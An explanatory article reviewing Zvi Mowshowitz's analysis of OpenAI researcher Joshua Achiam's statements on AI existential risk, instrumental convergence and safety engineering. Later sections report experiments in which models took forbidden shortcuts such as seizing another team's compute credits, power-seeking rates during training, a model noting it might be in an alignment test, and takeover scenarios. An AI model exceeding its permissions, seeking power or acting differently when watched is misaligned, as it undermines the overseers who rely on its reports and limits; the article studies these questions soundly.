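# Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of Joshua Achiam's public statements and OpenAI's plans

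## Who is Joshua Achiam, and why did Mowshowitz study his statements?

Joshua Achiam is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 until the summer of 2026. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave him the new role of head of mission alignment. The following month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), a long review of what Achiam had written on Twitter about the dangers of advanced AI. The post opens with an apology, because Mowshowitz had wrongly told his readers a week earlier that Achiam denied one of those dangers altogether.

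Both men use specialist terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value, so permanently losing control of the future can count as an existential catastrophe even if people survive.

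Misalignment means an AI pursuing aims that its makers and users did not intend. The term is broad enough that one reader, questioning Achiam in the comments under the post, specified AIs that conspire against people and their countermeasures, as opposed to AIs that users can trick into breaking their rules. Misuse, by contrast, is when a person who means harm asks an AI to do something and the AI does it.

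### Two careers

Achiam studied under the AI scholar Pieter Abbeel and specialised in safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Deep reinforcement learning trains large neural networks by trial and error, with rewards for good results. A program trained this way has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to let it learn without doing damage, which matters a good deal if it controls a robot or a vehicle.

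Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017, aged 25, and became a full-time employee in December. He worked on safety research at the time, according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, part of TechYes' updates on the court battle between Elon Musk and Altman. Many people in machine learning first heard of him through Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free course that OpenAI released in 2018 with Achiam as its main author. It takes newcomers from the basic mathematics of reinforcement learning to short working programs.

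Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter on AI that covers topics from product launches to legislation. He quotes other people at length and responds as he goes. He thinks advanced AI will not turn out well by default. In the Achiam post, he writes that good outcomes are possible, "but to get them we will have to engineer them."

A week earlier, in *AI #84*, Mowshowitz had reprinted with approval an analogy that explains the reasoning. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares building AGI to launching a moon rocket with every human being on board. The moon takes up very little of the sky, so a crew that does not know what it is doing will miss it, and people can say so without predicting where the rocket will end up. On this view, the builders bear the burden of proof. One reader of the newsletter rejected the comparison because he or she thought that AI systems, and the values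 they learn, tolerate errors far better than rockets do, and that alignment is an easier target than the moon.

Mowshowitz also had firm views about safety jobs at AI companies. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people worried about extinction could join a lab if they had judged its safety work legitimate and their own role would not turn into making models more powerful. That view gave him reason to look closely at who gets a job with "alignment" in its name.

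### The appointment of September 2024

Altman announced the appointment on 25 September 2024. Earlier that day, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had said that she was leaving after six and a half years. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) reports that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were also leaving. Altman named Mark Chen senior vice president of research and Jakub Pachocki chief scientist. Achiam's new role was one of several announcements in the same message, which helps explain how a hurried reader could mistake it for something else.

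Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduced the note that Altman sent to all employees. Altman described the head of mission alignment as "working across the company to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right", so that OpenAI would be in a place to succeed at its mission. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gives its promotion as the purpose of the team that Achiam led. (OpenAI broke up the team in early 2026 and made him chief futurist; he has since left, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) confirms.)

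"Mission alignment" is about whether a company stays true to its stated purpose, while alignment research is technical work on getting a model to do what its makers intend. Mia Glaese was the new head of alignment research at OpenAI. A head of alignment research decides which methods for controlling AI systems get staff and computing power, but Altman mentioned no authority over experiments when he described Achiam's role. Mowshowitz thought the views of whoever held either job were important, though he came to call the jobs "very different".

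### The mistaken reading

*AI #84* came out about a week after the announcement. In a section critical of OpenAI, Mowshowitz wrote that Achiam had sometimes tweeted useful things but had also tweeted some deeply troubling ones. He gave the example of a thread from 11 November 2022 in which Achiam offered advice to effective altruists, or EAs. Members of this movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many have concluded that reducing the risk from advanced AI is among the best options.

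Achiam told them to get better at judging which tail risks (unlikely but very bad outcomes) are real. He complained about predictions from people "clearly converting anxiety disorders into made-up numbers" about everyone dying within ten years. His own estimates were vanishingly small for doom from misaligned AGI by 2032 and perhaps 3% for a large accident, such as a serious cyberattack or an AI helping a bioterrorist.

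From this Mowshowitz concluded that Achiam, the new head of mission alignment, was "on record lecturing EAs that misalignment risk from AGI is not real." He was more tentative in the next sentences, where he granted that Achiam seemed to be trying to help and asked what it would mean if Achiam did not believe in existential risk from misalignment, and if he still held such views. The unqualified claim was the one that spread, and Mowshowitz later noted that other people had quoted it.

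The sentence originally contained a second mistake. It called Achiam the new head of "AI alignment", wording preserved in a reader's comment. The reader theorized that OpenAI kept giving the alignment job to competent people who then took it seriously and quit, most recently the co-founder John Schulman, so it was now trying someone who arrived with strong preconceptions against the risks. The reader predicted that Achiam would either change his mind and leave within a year or stay on for public relations. After finding Altman's actual description of the job, the reader added a note asking everyone to disregard the theory.

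Mowshowitz had tried to reach Achiam for comment, but Achiam missed the message, and Mowshowitz later called his attempt "stupidly executed". Once they were in touch, Mowshowitz added a note to *AI #84* saying so and that Achiam would probably respond in the next issue. On Mowshowitz's own site, the note adds that he still had concerns but no longer believed the passage described Achiam's views accurately. The copy on the mirror site GreaterWrong has the note without that retraction, probably because Mowshowitz edited the issue twice and the copy was made between the two edits.

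Mowshowitz published the full correction the following week. He apologized near the top of *AI #85*, repeated the apology further down for readers who had skipped it, and linked to the separate post. He stood by the rest of his section on OpenAI, but admitted that he had contacted Achiam in a poor way when better ones were available, and that he had not searched for Achiam's other statements on the subject. He wrote that his interpretation of the thread was reasonable if the thread was read in isolation.

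### How Mowshowitz built the post

*Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes Achiam's tweets, grouped by subject, and Mowshowitz responds to each tweet or group. The subjects include the likelihood of catastrophe, the value of ordinary safety practices, the film *Her*, and human values. Achiam read a draft to confirm that it had no major errors. His review is a useful check on whether the quotations are genuine and the gist is fair, but he could have found no major errors and still disagreed with most of Mowshowitz's answers.

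The tweets run from March 2021 to 23 March 2024, six months before the appointment, so everything in the post is evidence of what Achiam thought before he had the job. Of the fourteen dated statements, eight are from 2023 and only one is from 2021, but much of the later argument about whether ordinary safety engineering would be enough is based on that one tweet.

Most of the statements are also short and were written to particular people, which partly explains the original mistake. Achiam told effective altruists, whose estimates he found far too high, that their scenarios were very unlikely, but he stressed that the risk was real when he addressed Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known sceptic about existential risk. Reading only what he wrote to one audience therefore gives a one-sided picture of his views. Mowshowitz's wider search corrected for that, but he was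 still a critic choosing which tweets to print and in what order, and he sometimes left out what would have helped Achiam most. After one terse tweet saying that work on alignment and work on capabilities could not yet be told apart, he remarks that Achiam "offers good nuance" further down the thread but does not print it. The post includes little of Achiam's reasoning at length.

One of the tests in the post is weak because two very different forecasters both passed it. Achiam had claimed that almost all of Eliezer Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been wrong. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. Mowshowitz disagreed with Achiam, and instead of arguing the details he asked two AI models, Claude and o1-preview, to grade the predictions. Both models' grades leaned towards "mostly true". A reader then ran the same prompt on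 Claude for Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and also got "Mostly True". The reader suspected that Claude tends to give favorable answers about people.

### Was the first reading right after all?

Not everyone thought an apology was due. One commenter wrote that the initial interpretation now looked "entirely correct" given the additional context, and that Achiam was moving toward LeCun's position but had not reached it.

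Achiam's other statements clearly contradict the sentence Mowshowitz published. On 12 November 2022, the day after the thread quoted in *AI #84*, Achiam wrote of his own criticism that "this is not a claim that x-risk isn't real", and he called it plausible that AGI leads to such risk. In 2021 he had counted himself among "the x-risk people", though he expected most of them to reject his ideas about prevention. In April 2023 he said that x-risk was real, even if unlikely, and that AGI makes several kinds of it more likely. By March 2024 he was complaining that the discussion had swung too far towards "everything is fine".

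The commenter has a better case if the worry in *AI #84* is read more loosely, to mean that Achiam gave almost no weight to the disaster Mowshowitz most fears, in which an AI turns on people and kills them all within a few years. The fuller record supports that claim. Someone planning the next decade may give much the same attention to a risk that a colleague puts near zero as to one that the colleague thinks is unreal. The difference matters over a century, and for that period Achiam claimed only that the chance of everyone dying was much less than 100%.

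Mowshowitz may also have gone slightly too far in the other direction when he concluded that Achiam "clearly believes that misalignment risk from AGI is real". Most of the tweets his post quotes are about existential risk from AGI in general, and where Achiam names a route to catastrophe, it is usually an accident or human malice. In one example, a helpful, well-aligned AGI solves a scientific problem for people who then use the answer to build a superweapon. The best evidence for Mowshowitz's wording is indirect. In August 2023 Achiam described the world of *Her* as one where alignment "works well enough to avoid doom", which implies that it might not have. The reader who had asked Achiam to be specific about misalignment guessed that he thought it could be bad without being existential, while other dangers from AGI, such as new weapons in a war between great powers, could be existential.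 The tweets in the post are compatible with that guess.

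## How likely does Achiam think an AI catastrophe is, and what does he say of those more worried?

Achiam thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely, and that many people who expect one soon are reasoning badly. In November 2022 he put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million. This is the only precise probability of extinction in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, and it is easy to confuse with his statements about other events and time spans.

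| Possible event | Achiam's view |
|---|---|
| Everyone is dead within 10 years | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Everyone is dead within 100 years | "Much less than 100%" |
| AGI immediately and intentionally kills everyone (no time limit given) | Anyone who puts this at 5–10% or more is not thinking clearly |
| An existential catastrophe of any kind | A real risk, even if unlikely, and AGI makes several kinds more likely |
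| A hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI | Extremely unlikely; physical limits largely rule it out |
| Humanity gradually turns into something else | Moderately plausible, and most discussion neglects it |
| People use a helpful AGI's work to build a superweapon that destroys them | Possible within 100 years |

Achiam's remark about unclear thinking applies only to an AGI that kills everyone "immediately and intentionally". Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI systems will gain power over several decades and then push people aside would not be contradicting him. Mowshowitz still found the remark dismissive and overconfident. People define AGI differently, and he did not see how a 5% estimate from someone using another definition could prove that the person was confused.

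We learn very little from the hundred-year figure, since 1% and 50% are both much less than 100%. Mowshowitz noted that even his own estimate was consistent with it. He took it mainly as a sign that Achiam was tired of arguing with people who say 99% or more.

### Achiam's reasons

Achiam explained some of his thinking on 12 November 2022, in a thread of 28 tweets that Mowshowitz's post does not quote. He expected AI to run into bottlenecks on the way to superhuman performance in many fields. He claimed that an AI could not overcome these in the first week after it began to improve itself, but did not claim that doing so would take decades.

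Achiam also thought that safety researchers underrated the chance that an AGI would find cooperation useful. To avoid being shut down, it could make people so happy that they would want to help it. He considered this much more likely than mass murder.

Neither argument includes a calculation, and it is hard to see how they could support a figure as low as one in a million. The argument about happiness also leaves much to worry about. If an AGI keeps people alive and content so that they never interfere with it, they may still have lost control of the future.

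Achiam was more concerned about accidents. He thought a helpful AGI might assist people with something they didn't realize was dangerous when they asked for it. He expected critics to reply that a well-aligned AGI would notice and warn them, and he answered that it could not if people had divided up the information so that it never saw the whole project. In 2023 he added that the "vulnerable world hypothesis" seemed true. The hypothesis is that some future invention will wreck civilization unless societies become much better at controlling such inventions.

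Mowshowitz agreed that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without intending one, and he thought intention mattered less than many people suppose. But he fears a world where people do not have things under control. He said he would happily accept the level of risk in Achiam's superweapon example, where they otherwise do.

The two men also classify some outcomes differently. In his thread, Achiam complained that people treat existential risk as all or nothing, when one person might see a strange future as a disaster and another as a utopia. Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to keep AI aligned and under control. In the second, they have to find a stable way to live in the resulting world, which might not include humanity as it now exists. He said he was confused about which of these futures were valuable and had mostly been counting them as wins. If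 he counted them as losses, his estimate of doom would go up. Two people's estimates are therefore hard to compare unless they agree on what counts as doom.

### Can anyone be that sure?

Mowshowitz's main objection to the one-in-a-million figure is about model error. Achiam's estimate depends on his picture of how AI will develop, and that picture might be wrong. A full estimate has to include both possibilities:

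P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | picture right) × P(picture right) + P(catastrophe | picture wrong) × P(picture wrong)

When the risk is very small on someone's preferred picture, the second half of the sum can easily be larger than the first.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that come from neither man, that Achiam gave 1% credence to a rival view on which everyone has a 1% chance of dying within ten years. That alone would contribute 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times his stated figure of one in a million. To match his figure, he could give the rival view a credence of at most 1 in 10,000, which is a lot of confidence about a technology that nobody had yet built.

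Achiam's essay *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, which he linked in the thread, compares two pictures of the long-term future. In the first, the future is like a chaotic system, in which small changes during a short window decide whether everything is saved or lost. In the second, it is like a gas in statistical mechanics, where the behavior of single molecules averages out. On this view, many AI systems develop gradually, and things will most likely be fine if enough scientists take safety and ethics seriously. Achiam described his position as about 10% the first view and 90% the second.

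If that 10% is a probability, the chaotic picture can imply at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction by 2032 without pushing the total above one in a million. People who hold that picture would generally say the chance is far higher. The 10% might instead describe a blend of attitudes, and someone could accept the chaotic picture but expect the decisive period to come after 2032. Even so, a person who had almost ruled out the alternative would not write this way.

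One good reply open to Achiam is that he was estimating a very narrow event, in which every human being is physically dead by 2032. Mowshowitz raised this point on his behalf and said it made the number "less crazy". Someone could expect the world to be on an unavoidable path to extinction by 2032 and still think it very unlikely that everyone will have died by then.

Achiam could also say that the argument proves too much. If every frightening theory gets 1% credence, a hundred unrelated doomsday theories add up to a large risk, and nobody could call anything a one-in-a-million event. He would still need a reason for giving this theory so little weight, and his thread suggests one. He wrote that high estimates came from a culture where people punished disagreement socially and insiders demanded long, jargon-filled papers that critics had neither the time nor the standing to write. If so,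 the number of people who hold the view is weak evidence for it.

I think that reply justifies a discount, but not one of 10,000 to 1. Some of the people with much higher estimates were Achiam's own colleagues, who knew the technology as well as he did. And if he had said one in a thousand, he could still have made the same complaint about people who said 10%, and the objection from model error would have been weak.

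By 2026 he was putting more stress on uncertainty, at least on the related subject of AI and international security. He co-wrote an assessment of that subject, which his colleague Sasha Baker introduced in OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. She highlighted the "unusually wide band of uncertainty" about AI's effects and said this uncertainty was itself a source of strategic risk.

### Splitting the estimate

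One commenter under Mowshowitz's post wanted to know where the tiny number came from. The commenter offered Achiam four possible explanations:

- AGI will not exist by 2032.
- Only AI much smarter than AGI could take over, and it will not exist by 2032.
- Misalignment will cause problems, but nothing as bad as a takeover.
- A takeover is plausible but would not kill everyone.

These correspond roughly to the parts of a product:

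P(everyone dead by 2032) = P(AGI by 2032) × P(takeover by 2032 | AGI by 2032) × P(everyone dead by 2032 | takeover by 2032)

This leaves out deaths from accidents and human malice, which the commenter didn't ask about. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that AGI is certain to arrive by 2032 and that one takeover in ten would kill everyone by then. Achiam's figure then implies that the chance of a takeover by 2032 is at most 1 in 100,000. If he had instead thought AGI very unlikely by 2032, he could have been much more worried about what would follow AGI.

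The commenter thought that a successful takeover would very likely kill billions of people and end human control of the future, but probably would not kill everyone. The commenter therefore asked instead for the chance of a violent takeover by misaligned AI, given that AGI exists by 2032. The takeover could come later and involve more powerful systems. We would learn much more about Achiam's level of concern from his answer than from his ten-year extinction figure, because the question sets no deadline for the takeover and does not require that everyone die.

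### What to assume about everything else

In June 2023 Achiam objected to people arguing "for" or "against" existential risk. He told them to discuss how likely each scenario was, since nobody knew what definitely would or would not happen. Mowshowitz agreed in principle but thought the method misleading in practice, because people who use it tend to assume that anything they have not listed is safe.

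Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 0.5% chance. If the ten do not overlap, they add up to 5%. The remaining 95% includes every catastrophe that nobody thought of, so the chance of things turning out well is lower than 95%. The omission matters more when the danger comes from a system smarter than the people making the list.

A simple fix is to add an entry for "something else". Achiam's advice does not forbid this, and his tweet was aimed at people who claimed certainty. But people would still disagree about how probable that entry should be. Mowshowitz would give it a very high probability, since he thinks the good futures are the ones that need a detailed explanation. If he is wrong, his method errs in the opposite direction by treating every future he has not foreseen as a disaster.

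In his essay, Achiam explains why he has a different starting point. If abrupt events mostly cancel out, he argues, a future that nobody has described will probably resemble the average, which is fairly good. But he also warns that it would be very easy to make decisions about AI that cause a lot of harm or permanently close off better futures.

### Were the short timelines out of touch with reality?

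On 12 November 2022 Achiam also wrote that "the claimed timelines and probabilities" were "way, way out of connection to reality". Mowshowitz responded in 2024 that he had since heard such timelines from many people at OpenAI, including Altman, and was curious what Achiam thought about that.

Since then, some industry leaders have said that AGI has arrived. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) forecast "AGI level" technical capabilities within two to four years. In August 2026 Altman estimated that OpenAI would declare by December that it had achieved AGI internally, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI was here when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a claim Siegler (2026) qualified as "yes-ish" in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that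 "AGI has arrived", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). These people all have a commercial interest in whether AGI has arrived, and they do not share a definition of it.

Achiam was probably objecting to short timelines for existential catastrophe, not for AGI. In the opening tweet of his long thread, which the AI researcher David Krueger (2022) shared the next day, he called his own AGI timelines "short-ish (within two decades with things getting weird soon)". Further down, he specified that he was complaining about inflated estimates of existential risk within ten years. AGI in 2026 would fall inside his range, though near the early end. Altman's forecasts were about when AGI would arrive, so they do not contradict a claim about how soon everyone might die. If Achiam did mean that AGI within ten years was a fantasy, the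 last four years are strong evidence against him.

That claim covers another six years, and the fact that everyone is still alive is very weak evidence for it. Someone who in 2022 gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, would have put humanity's chance of surviving the first four years at 96%. The arrival of AGI is more informative, because it rules out the first of the commenter's four explanations. Anyone defending the one-in-a-million figure must now argue that takeover, or the death of everyone after it, is extraordinarily unlikely.

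Achiam's view of hard takeoffs has also become more important. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Ryan Greenblatt*, debated whether human-level AI could lead within about a year to tens of billions of superintelligences, each far better than human experts in every field. The episode's title gives 2032 as a possible date. Patel had been sceptical because he expected shortages of computing power and human expert data to slow progress. This resembles Achiam's argument about bottlenecks, but in his thread Achiam ruled out only a jump within the first week. A year-long jump could still be too fast for governments to respond.

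In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), Achiam still expects that the biggest changes may come gradually, and he believes society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it.

### What he said about the people who disagreed

In the November 2022 thread, Achiam described himself as on the edge of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, with friends in both, and called their oddities charming. He said he had mostly kept his complaints private until then because he feared airing them would harm work on AI safety.

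He also softened his earlier remark about anxiety disorders. He wrote that worrying about AGI was not in itself a product of anxiety, but that very high estimates of doom within ten years came from a culture of wild speculation shaped by anxiety. He thought this harmed safety work because outsiders noticed the bad claims and then discounted everyone in the field. Krueger said the thread made many good points that people working on existential safety underappreciated, though he had several significant disagreements with it.

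Explaining why people believe something does not show that the belief is false. A critic could just as easily say that employees of AI companies have reasons to find the risk small. Achiam's description of the culture may be accurate and might explain why bad estimates went unchallenged, but he still needed separate arguments to show that the estimates were bad.

Achiam criticized Yudkowsky most harshly. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and lower the legal limit on training over time. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

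The same day, Achiam responded that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He called the passage about airstrikes a direct call for violence and said it was no longer appropriate to take Yudkowsky seriously. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, told Achiam that he misunderstood how policy discussions work. Ngo argued that everyone who wants the police to arrest criminals favors some force, but nobody calls that advocating violence, and that the same goes for treaties. He added that Achiam was spreading the idea they both wanted to suppress. Achiam denied misunderstanding. He was worried about the effect of telling people that AI researchers are going to kill their children and that violence is acceptable to stop it.

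Ngo was right about what Yudkowsky had proposed. An airstrike that a coalition of governments orders after diplomacy fails is very different from an attack by a private person. Achiam's separate worry was how a desperate reader might respond, and a writer can create that danger without intending to. Yudkowsky addressed this at length three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that private violence could not work even for someone with no moral objection to it, because other researchers and companies would carry on. By contrast, people can predict and avoid lawful force.

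Mowshowitz defended Yudkowsky too, but he overstated the case. He wrote that using force as a last resort is how every law and treaty works, and "the only way they can work". Several commenters objected that countries usually respond to broken treaties with sanctions, diplomatic isolation or loss of cooperation, and very rarely with war. Mowshowitz's summary also leaves out that Yudkowsky's article proposed strikes on countries that had never signed the treaty.

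Yudkowsky was more careful. Two days after the article came out, he conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening to strike a non-signatory was "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also stressed that he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other country might retaliate with them.

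The commenters under Mowshowitz's post disagreed about how far the proposal departs from normal practice. One pointed out that countries already use force against pirates without needing a treaty. Another knew of no case in which countries had enforced such a rule against a nuclear power that had not signed, but thought a strike would seem reasonable if the target were a careless laboratory making a virus that could kill everyone. A third replied that the taboo against risking nuclear war is far stronger than other international norms, so the proposal would be an extreme escalation even if it were justified. Much of the disagreement depends on probability estimates, because someone who thinks the datacenter has a good chance of killing everyone may accept a risk of nuclear exchange that someone with Achiam's estimates would find appalling.

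Achiam also claimed that almost all of Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been wrong. The "mostly true" grades from Claude and o1-preview do little to settle this. Gary Marcus got the same grade, and Mowshowitz's prompt asked each model to choose Yudkowsky's most important predictions and then grade them as a group, so the models chose the evidence they judged. According to Claude's answer, some of Yudkowsky's more extreme predictions, about sudden jumps in capability and imminent existential risk, had not come true so far, and those are the ones Achiam most disputed. A fairer test would have people score a fixed list of dated predictions without knowing who made them.

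## Would ordinary safety engineering be enough for advanced AI?

In March 2021 Achiam wrote that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields, "we'll get there." Developers would look for hazards, decide which ones matter most, and write up the analysis so that others could follow it. He thought most people worried about existential risk had made a very stupid mistake by rejecting these practices wholesale.

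Mowshowitz agreed that AI companies need ordinary safety practices. He wrote that some major labs fell well short and had no intention of changing, so an OpenAI employee who believed strongly in these practices was doing a lot of good. But he did not expect the practices to be enough, except perhaps by making a company realize that it had to stop. He thought anyone very confident that they would be enough was not thinking clearly, the same complaint Achiam had made about people with high estimates of doom.

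Achiam's view that ordinary safety practices would be enough for advanced AI sounds more recent in the closing summary of *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* than it was. Earlier in the post, Mowshowitz says Achiam believed this "at least in 2021", but in the summary he uses the present tense. None of the later tweets in the post repeats the claim.

### Hazard analysis for a language model

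Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, including Achiam, tried the approach in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) by applying hazard analysis to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. They first tested what Codex could do, because listing a system's hazards requires knowing its abilities. Then they listed possible harms and rated each for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

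The two ratings together determine what happens next. One hazard was that Codex might respond to buggy code by adding more bugs, leaving the finished program open to attack. The team rated this 2B, which means the developer must stop and fix the problem. With controls such as automatic security checks and extra training, the rating fell to 2C, which means senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

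This work is useful, and it catches problems that a debate about extinction would miss. But even for a system that struggled to keep track of four related variables, Khlaaf and her co-authors reported that the standard severity categories did not cover the new harms, that they often lacked the data to calculate probabilities, and that little was known about how such models fail.

Their scale also has no level above "catastrophic", a category that includes a single death. A hazard rated catastrophic but improbable is acceptable once management has reviewed it. Someone who shared Achiam's very low estimate of extinction by 2032 could therefore follow the procedure and carry on, while someone with Mowshowitz's estimates would have to stop. A team could add a higher severity level, but it would still have to estimate the probability, which the two men disagree about.

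Testing is also harder when the system can recognize a test. A bridge carries a load the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. In a 2026 experiment described below, one of Google's Gemini models wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Such remarks were rare, with 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, but researchers reading a transcript can't see suspicions that a model never writes down. Engineers in other fields have learned many of their rules from accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

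Achiam may have thought of safety as part of making AI work at all, as it is for an engineer designing an aircraft. That would fit his August 2022 tweet, which he reaffirmed in March 2024, that alignment and capabilities work are impossible to tell apart. Mowshowitz agreed that most alignment work also makes models more capable, but thought people could usually tell the two apart.

### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

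Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals share subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. If it holds for advanced AI, ordinary safety engineering faces an unusual problem, because the system has a reason to work against its own safety controls.

Achiam questioned the thesis in March 2023. He noted that any goal of the form "cause X" can be rewritten as "cause X by means of actions Y", where Y spells out exactly how. There are a huge number of these detailed goals, and many give an agent no use for extra power. If almost all possible goals are harmless in this way, an AI whose goals come out slightly wrong will almost certainly be harmless too. Achiam's point was that nobody knew whether this was so, and that people who worried about existential risk were treating the thesis as something that required no proof.

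Suppose a household robot has the goal of making sure there is always milk in the fridge. Extra money would help it, and so would stopping people from switching it off. Now suppose its goal is to walk to the corner shop at eight, buy one carton with the coins on the table, and do nothing else. More money wouldn't help it do that, and resisting being switched off would violate its goal.

The words "do nothing else" are essential because, without them, the robot might still lock the door to stop anyone from interrupting its trip to the shop.

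Mowshowitz accepted that enough constraints on a goal could remove the incentive. But he thought the goals that matter are the ones people would plausibly give an AI, and he expected the incentive to be common among those. This is a good reply, because people ask for help when they want a result and do not want to work out every step, and the second robot comes home with nothing if the shop is shut. Mowshowitz added that most humans spend most of their lives doing things only as a means to something else.

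Mowshowitz was less fair to Achiam's mathematics. Achiam had asked what would follow if the goals that lead to power-seeking were a set of "measure zero", and Mowshowitz called the suggestion absurd. One commenter explained that a set of measure zero can still have infinitely many members. For example, the chance that a randomly chosen real number is a fraction is zero, even though there are infinitely many fractions. Finding plenty of goals that lead to power-seeking therefore doesn't refute Achiam's suggestion. The commenter still doubted that the measure was zero, and in any case developers do not pick goals at random.

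The philosopher David Thorstad has since developed a stronger version of Achiam's doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that agents may not pursue power even when it would be useful to them, because they care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and he argues that the leading arguments fail to show this. Mowshowitz's everyday examples don't show it either, since most people who want money never try to take over the world.

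But Thorstad's own evidence about current models is thin. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and its answer was no. A model's answer to a hypothetical reveals little about what the model does when a rule gets in the way of its work.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested that directly. They gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an approved method and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one job, an agent running short of cloud-computing credits could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in about 5% of runs. When the researchers blocked the approved method, the rate rose from 2% to 18%. When they permitted the shortcut but made it useless, almost no model took it.

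So models do sometimes break rules to finish a task, which is a small-scale version of what Mowshowitz expected. But two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none, and the researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users. Training also makes a difference. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed the model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model's rate of power-seeking and similar behavior rose from 25% to 46% early on, then fell to 12% by the end.

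These results support Achiam's demand that people investigate the question instead of assuming the answer. They fit less well with the idea that power-seeking might be vanishingly rare. Neither experiment involved an AI with a realistic chance of taking over, so Thorstad's question about catastrophe remains open.

### Why would an AI seize what people give it?

In April 2023 Achiam pointed out what he called a big hole in discussions of AI safety. Many people were preparing for an AI that takes power by force or stealth, but "it won't have to take what it is given freely". Companies wanted AI to handle increasingly complex decisions with little or no human oversight, so he considered any safety plan that relied on AI never getting power "dead on arrival".

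Mowshowitz agreed and went further, arguing that once AI is better than people at a task, any person, company or country that refuses to hand the task over falls behind. He thought the only lasting ways to prevent the handover were to stop people from building such AI or to stop them from giving it power.

Achiam proposed assuming that AI will have power and making it reliable in each kind of decision it takes. For example, he wanted developers to learn how people make financial decisions, then train the AI not to take risks that could wipe out its owner. They would also limit how much it could spend on its own computing power and retraining, and keep it from favoring one side in politics. He thought broad questions such as how to detect power-seeking were useless compared with this kind of thorough work.

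Mowshowitz replied that this assumes separate AIs with narrow, well-defined jobs. He said customers want one general agent they can ask to improve their lives or businesses, and want it to do many things Achiam's rules would forbid.

The consumer agents of late 2026 are a reasonable test of both predictions. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A user gives the dot a goal, and it keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask" and gives examples as different as hunting for an apartment and finding customers for a growing business. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to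 websites through a password manager.

Achiam was right about the handover, since people are voluntarily connecting these agents to their accounts without an AI having to trick them. But the product's design supports Mowshowitz. A dot is a single general agent that does loosely specified tasks across thousands of apps, so nobody could write rules for everything it might do.

OpenAI has kept more human oversight than either man's argument would suggest. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users approve purchases, choose what the dot may do on its own, and can pause it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, found in the help pages that when nobody has asked for anything, a dot can only do research that changes nothing. These are ordinary safety controls like those Achiam favored in 2021, though they apply to whole classes of action,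 not to particular fields such as finance.

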